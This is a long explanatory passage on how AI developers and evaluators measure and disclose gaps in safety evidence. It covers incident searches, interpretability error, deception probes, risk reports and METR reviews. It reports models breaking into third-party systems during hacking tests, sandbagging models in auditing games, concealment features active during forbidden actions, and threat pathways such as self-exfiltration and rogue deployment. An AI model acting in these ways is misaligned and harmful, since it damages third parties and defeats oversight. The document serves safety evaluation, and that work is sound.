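The same problems arise when a developer searches old records for failures. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it reported three incidents. It used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR's upcoming independent investigation of the incidents. The missing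 set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

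Readers could not tell from the number of transcripts, 141,000, whether the right ones were included. They needed to know how Anthropic had decided which tests could have reached the internet, and whether anyone had checked that decision against network records. A hospital would make the same kind of error if it searched only the transcripts labelled "booking" for leaks when its agent also answered billing questions under another label.

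The second search was much broader, but it could still have missed incidents. About 98 percent of the transcripts went through only the first scan, so Claude would not have seen an incident that lacked the signs that scan looked for. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search finds nearly everything. Even if those four were a random sample, a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also ruled out only incidents of similar or worse severity, so milder ones may remain.

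AISI also searched its past evaluations and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts, containing close to four million messages, by the time iTnews reported on the incident. Those totals would be more informative alongside the number of evaluations still to search and the share of known incidents that the scan could find.

After a search of its own, the booking agent's developer could write:

> We searched all 300,000 conversations that the web server recorded between March and May, and checked that total against the billing records. The search did not cover telephone conversations. It found 18 of the 20 leaks that a colleague had hidden in the transcripts.

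### The tested system and the deployed one

A test result applies to the configuration that the testers used. The hacking tests ran without cyber safeguards. Fable 5, the generally available sibling of Mythos 5, has such safeguards, and Anthropic found that they would have blocked the three of its own incidents that it studied in depth. The tests therefore left out a protection that Fable 5's customers have. But iTnews reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation for defensive security work, ships without those safeguards, so its customers cannot discount the results on that basis.

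Small changes to a model can matter even when tests show little difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that taught it to respect boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

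The tests could not reliably distinguish the two versions, but that did not show the versions were equally safe. A developer in that position should report the smallest difference its tests could have detected, so that decision-makers can judge whether a smaller difference would still matter.

The booking agent's developer could connect its results to a particular configuration and state when they expire:

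> We tested version 4 with the instructions and calendar tool in use on 1 March. We ran it without the permission filter that the hospital will use. The tests should be repeated after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the records it can read.

The hospital could write that last sentence into its contract. It would also need the developer to announce every change, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it without the customer installing anything.

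## What an interpretability finding leaves unexplained

A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over, so developers also look for evidence inside the model. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by the computations that produce it. They typically find that a feature (a pattern of internal activity that seems to stand for a concept), or a pathway of connected features, accounts for some behaviour. Such a finding explains only part of the model's activity. Researchers can measure the unexplained part in several ways, but it may be unsafe even if it is small.

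### Reconstruction error

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads many concepts across the same numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite this list as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder estimates which features are present and how strongly, and its decoder adds them up to rebuild the list. If x is the original list and x̂ the rebuilt one, the reconstruction error is x − x̂. Researchers usually report it as a share of the variance, where x̄ is the average list:

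share unexplained = (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

This figure doesn't count cases where people misinterpret the features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report that they mislabelled several features even in simple addition. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected a 6 being added to a 9. They expect such errors to be worse for vaguer concepts such as refusal.

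### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues studied how features lead to a particular answer. They replaced part of each layer with features trained to imitate it, then drew an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each feature contributes to later ones. When a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph had three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

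For a small 18-layer model, the largest version of the replacement chose the same next token as the original on just 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because the researchers had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

The researchers add the missing activity back as "error nodes" to match the original model exactly on a given prompt. Arrows lead out of these nodes but not into them, so a reader can see that something affected the answer but not what it was or where it came from. In one representative graph, 61 percent of the influence on the answer could be traced through features back to the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes.

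Even that figure doesn't account for how the model computes its attention, which determines the earlier tokens it draws on. When asked to pick the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features on option B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. No error node marks this gap, because the method takes attention as given.

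### Running only the explained parts

Researchers can also put the rebuilt activations into the model and see how much worse it performs. They measure its loss, which is higher when it predicts the next token badly, and compare it with the loss after setting the layer's activity to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rebuilt − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose the original model's loss is 2, the rebuilt model's is 2.8, and the loss with the layer set to zero is 10. The explanation then recovers 90 percent of the loss, but this score is high because the comparison is with a model that barely works. The increase of 0.8 over the original loss means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls by more than half.

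The result can also depend heavily on the layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tested a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, on a small model that writes stories. The crosscoder recovered more than 90 percent of the loss in the first layer and 13 percent in the last.

### When 95 percent is explained

Suppose the booking agent's developer can explain 95 percent of the variance in one layer over its 3,000 test conversations. In one conversation in 100, a pattern missing from the dictionary makes the agent report a change that it knows it has not made. The pattern accounts for 2 percent of the variance in those conversations, and therefore for this share of the total:

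0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percent

The unexplained 5 percent could contain 250 patterns of that size. Even if the developer explained 99.9 percent, the remainder could contain five. Meanwhile, the agent would be deceiving about 100 patients a day.

Average performance would not reveal the pattern either. The original model and the rebuilt one could behave identically in 99 conversations out of 100, so the developer would have to compare them one conversation at a time. If the original falsely reported a change and the rebuilt model did not, the cause would probably be in the unexplained part. But the developer can make this comparison only for kinds of deception it has already noticed.

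### What the remainder contains

The unexplained activity is not just random noise, which makes it more worrying. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a simple linear formula applied to the original activations could predict about half of the error and more than 90 percent of its size, in models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly the same size as long as the number of active features didn't change. If that trend continues, making the dictionary larger will never explain everything. The unpredictable part seems to contain fewer undiscovered features, but restoring it still improved the model's performance about as much as its size would suggest.

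Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. This is a concern if those passages are unusual, because attackers often use unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware written with garbled spelling and random capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the garbled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

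To use this pattern, a developer could rank the booking agent's conversations by reconstruction error and test more conversations like those with the highest error. The error would show where the explanation is weakest, though not what the explanation leaves out.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* traces part of the error to features that act together. A dictionary treats features as separate, but the agent might be honest with impatient patients and honest when a clinic is full, but lie when both are true. The researchers trained a crosscoder to reduce such interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, this crosscoder retained 63 percent of the performance it otherwise recovered, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder. They also report early evidence of significant interactions in "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see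 a trigger. Unexplained activity might therefore itself become a warning sign.

### Proofs that grade an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure what an explanation misses more strictly, by using it to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The further this bound falls below the true accuracy, the more the explanation has left out.

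Researchers trained 151 tiny models to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. Running each model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy, but no one could do this for a real language model.

An explanation of how a model works allows a shorter proof. Each model studied gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies the number that receives the most attention. The proofs can therefore check a few worst cases instead of whole groups of inputs. Wherever the explanation is inexact, the proof assumes that the unexplained part does as much damage as possible.

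| Proof | Accuracy proven, on average | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the main parts of the model | 28.3% | 2 million |

The last row means that the proof cannot rule out that the models are usually wrong without more information about the parts it simplifies. It does not show that they are usually wrong.

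This caution makes the method hard to scale. When Gross and colleagues simplified several connected parts, they had to assume that each small error made the others worse. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

Later work has extended the method to other small models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied it to a type of component that the first models lacked. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used it to examine two published explanations that disagreed about how the same kind of network works. Neither explanation yielded a useful bound. The paper's own explanation yielded a proof of at least 95 percent accuracy for 45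 percent of the networks trained, three times faster than checking every input. The method is therefore already useful for exposing incomplete explanations.

An interpretability finding is far from a proof that a language model is safe. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes how to build proofs about a model from a crosscoder instead of by hand. The errors were small enough to give a useful bound for one component of a layer, but too large to give one for the whole 33-million-parameter story model. Even a proof of 95 percent accuracy would not show which inputs make up the other 5 percent. To prove anything about deception, the booking agent's developer would first have to define it mathematically.

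### What a silent probe shows

A probe is not designed to explain the whole model. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. If the probe is meant to detect deception, a lower threshold catches more of it but also raises more false alarms.

AUROC, the most common summary of a probe's accuracy, is the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. It does not show how many deceptive examples the probe catches at a given threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs. At 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. The probe read the activations of a second model replaying the deceptive agent's transcripts, so these figures may not apply to a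 probe that reads the agent's own activations.

The booking agent's probe flagged nothing in 3,000 conversations. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would have flagged about 30 honest ones. This suggests that the developer set the threshold so high that fewer than one honest conversation in 1,000 would be flagged. If the probe were like the one in *AgentDecept*, it would catch at most 19 percent of deceptive conversations at that threshold, and probably far fewer.

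By the earlier formula for a scorer that misses failures, if a probe catches 19 percent of deception, 3,000 conversations without an alarm rule out only deception rates above about 1 in 190. At the hospital, that rate would mean more than 50 deceptive conversations a day. A probe that raised 30 false alarms would have been better evidence than one that raised none, provided someone had checked each alarm.

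As with the oracle, the developer can estimate how much the probe misses by testing it on planted failures. The simplest way to get them is to instruct the agent to lie. The developer could then report:

> We told the agent to report 60 changes it had not made, and the probe flagged 41 of those reports. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 1 in 100 honest answers. We have not tested the probe on lies that we did not ask for.

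### Planted lies and real ones

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief to achieve something. They describe three ways planted examples can fall short.

A model that gives a false answer may be acting on reflex. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A model may also be playing a part, as when a developer tells it to act as a dishonest receptionist. Or its instructions may have changed what it believes. If a developer tells a booking agent that changes appear in the calendar an hour late, the agent may report a failed change as a success because it believes the change went through.

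Smith and colleagues suggest testing how the behaviour responds to small changes in the situation. For example, the developer could tell the agent that the patient is looking at the live calendar. If the false reports stopped, this would suggest the agent had been taking the patient's beliefs into account. Each example takes work to test, and the answer may still be unclear.

A probe that works in one case may fail in another. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform deliberately and another tried to identify them. Probes clearly indicated deception in one model, Cedar. In another, Oak, the probes' deception scores were no higher when the model was underperforming than when it had received the password that restored its ability. Harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, also set off the probes.

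Part of the trouble is that deception takes several forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single probe raised a standard accuracy score by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds that some published "deception" probes are effectively lie detectors because of their training data. Such a probe might miss an agent that misled a patient with true statements alone.

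The booking agent's developer can estimate the probe's miss rate by comparing the agent's reports with the calendar. If that check found 12 false reports nobody had asked for, and the probe had flagged nine, the observed miss rate would be 25 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 57 percent, and some of the 12 might be honest mistakes rather than lies. The calendar check is also better than the probe at catching false reports. The probe would be most useful for lies that no record can expose, such as telling a patient that waiting will do no harm, but its miss rate would also be hardest to estimate for those lies.

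### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. The argument was that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. Nanda explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He replies that the argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools miss things, nobody has a true account of a model's workings to check them against, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways that researchers can't interpret with these tools.

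Researchers might find a deceptive mechanism, but Nanda's most important objection is that if they don't, they may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90 percent of the model, or 99.99 percent, to rule one out. The example of the 250 patterns shows that no percentage is enough by itself.

One commenter on Nanda's post suggested getting around this by running only the part of a model that researchers understood, say 99.9 percent, and leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts it addressed. A third pointed out that a rebuilt model might still carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its features. The proposal is sound in principle, but the 13 percent recovered in the story model's last layer suggests it is a long way from practical.

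Nanda's conclusion is a forecast about systems much more capable than people, and he says he is not that confident in it. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer of defence. Probes take so little compute that developers can run them on every conversation and send suspicious ones to a slower, more careful check. Probes are useful even if they miss a lot, as long as they catch some of what the other checks miss.

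Recent results support this more modest role. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with a language model that read the agents' transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than the language model did, and for one large model the difference was 25 to 28 percentage points. Since the two safeguards may fail together, the hospital should also ask how often the probe catches sabotage that the language model misses.

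### Interpretability in system cards

Developers now use these methods in system cards, the reports they publish about new models, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a version from its later training. The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

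Another summary, *Section 4a*, reports that features for concealment and rule-breaking were often active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of this. This is a strong use of interpretability because the evidence is positive and behavioural tests had already shown that something was wrong. The assessment also found no coherent misaligned goals, but this finding is much weaker because examining a single layer of an earlier version could easily miss them. The summary adds that "non-negligible risks remain".

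The November system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a more systematic procedure. As cheema describes it, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for internal states such as awareness of being tested. The 43 percent figure given earlier for test awareness counts only scores of 6 or more, so it leaves out scores from 2 to 5, which cover weak evidence and states unconnected to anything the model did.

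The card carefully defines its lowest score, 1, as meaning that the state is "absent from the readouts", which describes what the tools detected. A hospital manager could easily take this to mean that the state was absent from the model. To judge how well a 1 supports that conclusion, the manager would need to know how often the same procedure gives a 1 to a transcript in which the state was present.

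## What AI developers and their reviewers disclose about gaps

A system card describes one model, but in a risk report a developer argues that the combined danger from all its current models is acceptably small. A risk report therefore shows how the developer treats gaps in a whole safety argument. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) discloses many gaps, some of them embarrassing, but often doesn't indicate how large they are.

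### How Anthropic divides the risk

The most explicit argument in the report concerns misalignment. Anthropic's definition, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes in full, has two parts. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic wrote for the model. The company then adds up the catastrophic harm it expects from three sources:

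total risk = risk through eight listed pathways + risk through any other pathway + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

The listed pathways include a model quietly doing poor safety research, planting flaws in code to help later models, copying itself out of the company's computers and undermining decisions in major governments. Anthropic divides the risk from these pathways again. Some misalignment is already known. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or may depend on a particular context. Each of these parts has three factors:

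risk = P(misalignment exists) × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This scheme covers every case, because every pathway is either listed or unlisted and every misalignment is either known or unknown. thezvi accepts the equations as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure their terms.

Anthropic mostly fills these gaps with verbal estimates rather than numbers. It considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and its safeguards "somewhat likely" to mitigate the resulting harm. One reader might take this to mean a 1 percent chance of misalignment, with 30 percent of the harm getting past the safeguards. Another might take it to mean 5 percent and 50 percent. The second reader's estimate of the risk would be more than eight times the first's.

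The factors also depend on each other. thezvi objects that pervasive misalignment that is still unknown must already have escaped detection, so safeguards that rely on detection would probably miss it too. Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too, which is the kind of shared weakness Hawkins and colleagues advised authors to look for.

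### The pathways that nobody listed

Anthropic addresses the possibility of unlisted pathways in a separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", as Graydon recommended for hazard lists. This makes the question of missing pathways explicit, so readers can challenge Anthropic's answer.

thezvi does attack it, using a comparison with machine learning. Developers judge a model on a held-out test set, which consists of examples they did not use in training. Success on the eight pathways would be good evidence about an unexpected ninth only if Anthropic had not designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. Since it had, its success with them may not carry over. The objection is sound, though it applies to every list of hazards. A developer could partly answer it by asking outsiders to invent new pathways and recording how often the existing safeguards would have dealt with them.

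The list has also changed. Anthropic's first such report, a pilot on Claude Opus 4, identified nine representative pathways after six months' work that drew on hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The August 2026 list has eight. Anthropic may have merged two pathways, but the change is easy to miss, like the disappearance of electric shock from the insulin pump's list of hazards.

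Outsiders can sometimes identify what a list leaves out. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises the concern that a model might become misaligned while in use and pass the problem to other running copies. This risk could grow as companies give models lasting memory and more access to each other's work. Redwood Research found that only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos had explicitly discussed the risk.

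The definition of the threat also excludes harm that a model does not intend, such as damage from sloppy code or honest mistakes. thezvi thinks the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face shows that this is too narrow, because much of the damage was incidental, including the accidental corruption of a training pipeline. Under this definition, a booking agent that moved an urgent scan by mistake would add nothing to the hospital's total risk.

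### Gaps with a name and gaps with a size

Anthropic lists four limitations of its misalignment argument:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

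These disclosures are candid, and readers learn from each that an error would probably make the true risk higher than the estimate, but not how much higher. That gap may be unavoidable for covert capabilities, because a model that has them could defeat the tests meant to measure them. Evaluation awareness is easier to measure, for instance by running the same test with and without an announcement that it is a test.

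Anthropic quantified one gap, the difference between its tested models and Model 2, which it uses internally and has no plans to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a public release. It scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index of general capability, with wide error bars, and thezvi equates that lead to roughly a month of progress.

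Another measure is less reassuring. On a benchmark that tests whether models can find the root causes of problems Anthropic's staff had already solved, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. A developer who reports how far an untested system is from a tested one should therefore choose a measure related to the danger. For misalignment, the ability to do research inside the company is probably more relevant than a general average.

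Anthropic says it does not claim to secure its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against certain attackers, including sophisticated insiders and states with new hacking methods. It also lists ten security controls but redacts its caveats on six of them. A security blogger points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company does not identify which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have a weakness worth mentioning, but they cannot fully rely on any particular one.

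Other parts of the argument depend on nobody having seen a problem. Anthropic reasons that experience with its earlier models makes unknown pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is good evidence only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment, and the hacking exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems give reason to doubt that. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates to January, went unnoticed for even longer.

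These incidents involved a few unusual tests, not widespread misbehaviour, so they do not refute Anthropic's claim. But a developer who argues "we would have noticed" should say what comparable problems it has noticed, how long it took to notice them and who spotted them first.

### Eleven months without a filter

The largest gap Anthropic disclosed concerned biological weapons. Its models are supposed to run behind classifiers, programs that block requests for help with such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

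A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The lack of warnings in the log was therefore no evidence that the filters were working.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

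This describes the gap much better than a general warning would, because readers learn how many people had access, for how long, and what Anthropic did to look for harm. The conclusion still depends on how much the scan missed. Anthropic could estimate that from the red-teaming transcripts, because it knows which contractors were deliberately asking for harmful content. The share of their successful attempts that the scan marked would estimate its detection rate, at least for attempts of that kind.

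Anthropic also concluded that other problems of this sort are more likely to exist than it had thought. That inference is right, and developers seldom put it in writing. The company published its first Risk Report under its current policy in February, while the filters were still off. It now admits that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has changed that report's rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". Readers could not have found the gap by examining the report's arguments, because the arguments left out the platforms. An engineer might have found it in a day by listing every route to the models and checking which ones had filters.

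### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot. METR had much more evidence for some reviews than for others, and the phrase "an outside reviewer agreed" would hide that difference because it could describe most of them.

METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and listed its public and non-public evidence separately. The public evidence included METR's own measurements of the model, and the non-public evidence included five passages that Anthropic had redacted. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR agreed the risk was low but was concerned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests.

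Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or vetoed its publication, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

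A developer's veto over publication weakens a favourable review even if the developer never uses it, because readers cannot know whether an unfavourable review would have been published. The reviewers were right to disclose the veto. METR's record of publishing criticism, especially its review from May, is some reassurance.

### A conclusion without enough support

In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

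Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which filled a gap in the evidence with the reassuring answer. In a small survey, a single answer can noticeably change the result.

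Another hole in the argument was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, when AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, before reaching that point.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

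A hospital manager who read only that METR "agreed" would miss most of what the review found. Even if the conclusion is right about Opus 4.6, the same survey could mislead Anthropic about a later model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it kept the fault visible by publishing separate reviews of the original and the planned revision. It recommended that readers refer to the review of the original.

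### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same subject came up again in August. Under Anthropic's policy, its models cross an early-warning threshold if AI doubles the pace of the company's progress. In public, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

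METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence therefore reported the central estimate accurately, but it left out uncertainty large enough to change the answer. Readers could reasonably have supposed that the company was well short of the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but also thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then.

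METR published its own estimate the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

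The benchmark scores behind that judgement gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An interval that omits a major source of uncertainty is another result that covers only part of its claim, so readers need to know what it includes. By also publishing the wider range, METR made clear that the data could not establish whether the true figure was above or below two.

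### Redaction statements

Anthropic (2025) explained in the pilot that it removes text from its own reports if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The company gave the removed text to METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate, so readers do not have to take the company's word that it removed only what it needed to.

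For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to check the draft for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redaction. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that the model's review was favourable overall but made three criticisms: that one part of the draft was more reassuring than the record supported, that a mechanism for keeping test material out of training data had repeatedly failed, and that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without fixing every problem.

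The criticisms are more useful than the praise because people at Anthropic can check each one against the company's records. The praise comes from a model whose trustworthiness is under review, so it would be worth little if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

METR negotiated a rule for how its own publications could describe evidence it may not reveal. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR stated at the top of the page that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

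The table shows readers which conclusions rest on public data and which rest on METR's word. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents, and conceded that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

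There may be a good reason for the redactions, but they leave the same gap. METR had several plausible interpretations of the redacted evidence and was uncertain how to weigh them. Outsiders might weigh them differently but cannot do so without seeing the evidence, which supports Cotra's case for publishing it.

### Reports that cover other companies

METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The study examined rogue deployments, in which AI agents would run inside a company without its permission. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's collection of METR's posts, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR added that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was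 important to its conclusions. This gives readers much better grounds for trust than the redaction statement in November, though that statement was still more informative than none.

METR limited the study to agents that intentionally cause harm within an AI company. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that METR explicitly excluded the indirect undermining of human control, which would presumably include an agent steadily giving managers slanted advice. METR concluded that agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones. Disclosing the exclusion helps readers see that this conclusion doesn't cover every way people could lose control. They still cannot tell whether METR studied most of the danger or a small part of it, because the disclosure includes no estimate of the excluded risk.

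The study also covered a clear period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. That is more precise than Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, which extended to "immediate successors", but the study's findings appeared about two months after the period ended.

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. With such a checklist, an evaluator asks the developer to confirm assumptions that an outsider cannot test. The evaluator still has to trust the answers, but the developer has made specific statements that could later prove false.

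In June 2026, OpenAI also described a way to forecast a model's behaviour by simulating its deployment, using about 1.3 million conversations. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, and the method could not cover behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. From that figure, the hospital could see that such a test would not establish its limit of one leak in 3.65 million conversations.

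Few companies have described their own failures in as much detail as Anthropic. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This makes it risky to compare companies by counting the problems they disclose, because the company that discloses the most will look the least safe.

### What the rules ask for

Anthropic writes its risk reports to meet its own policy. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a report should contain factual information, threat models, evidence, mitigations, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions. Anthropic also promises to work towards regular, public and comprehensive outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing the company, had the power to request such a review of the August report but had not done so by the time of publication.

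A company could supply everything on that list without stating the size of any gap. The requirement to review past decisions is the most useful for this purpose because it gives a developer a reason to correct an earlier rating, as Anthropic did for February.

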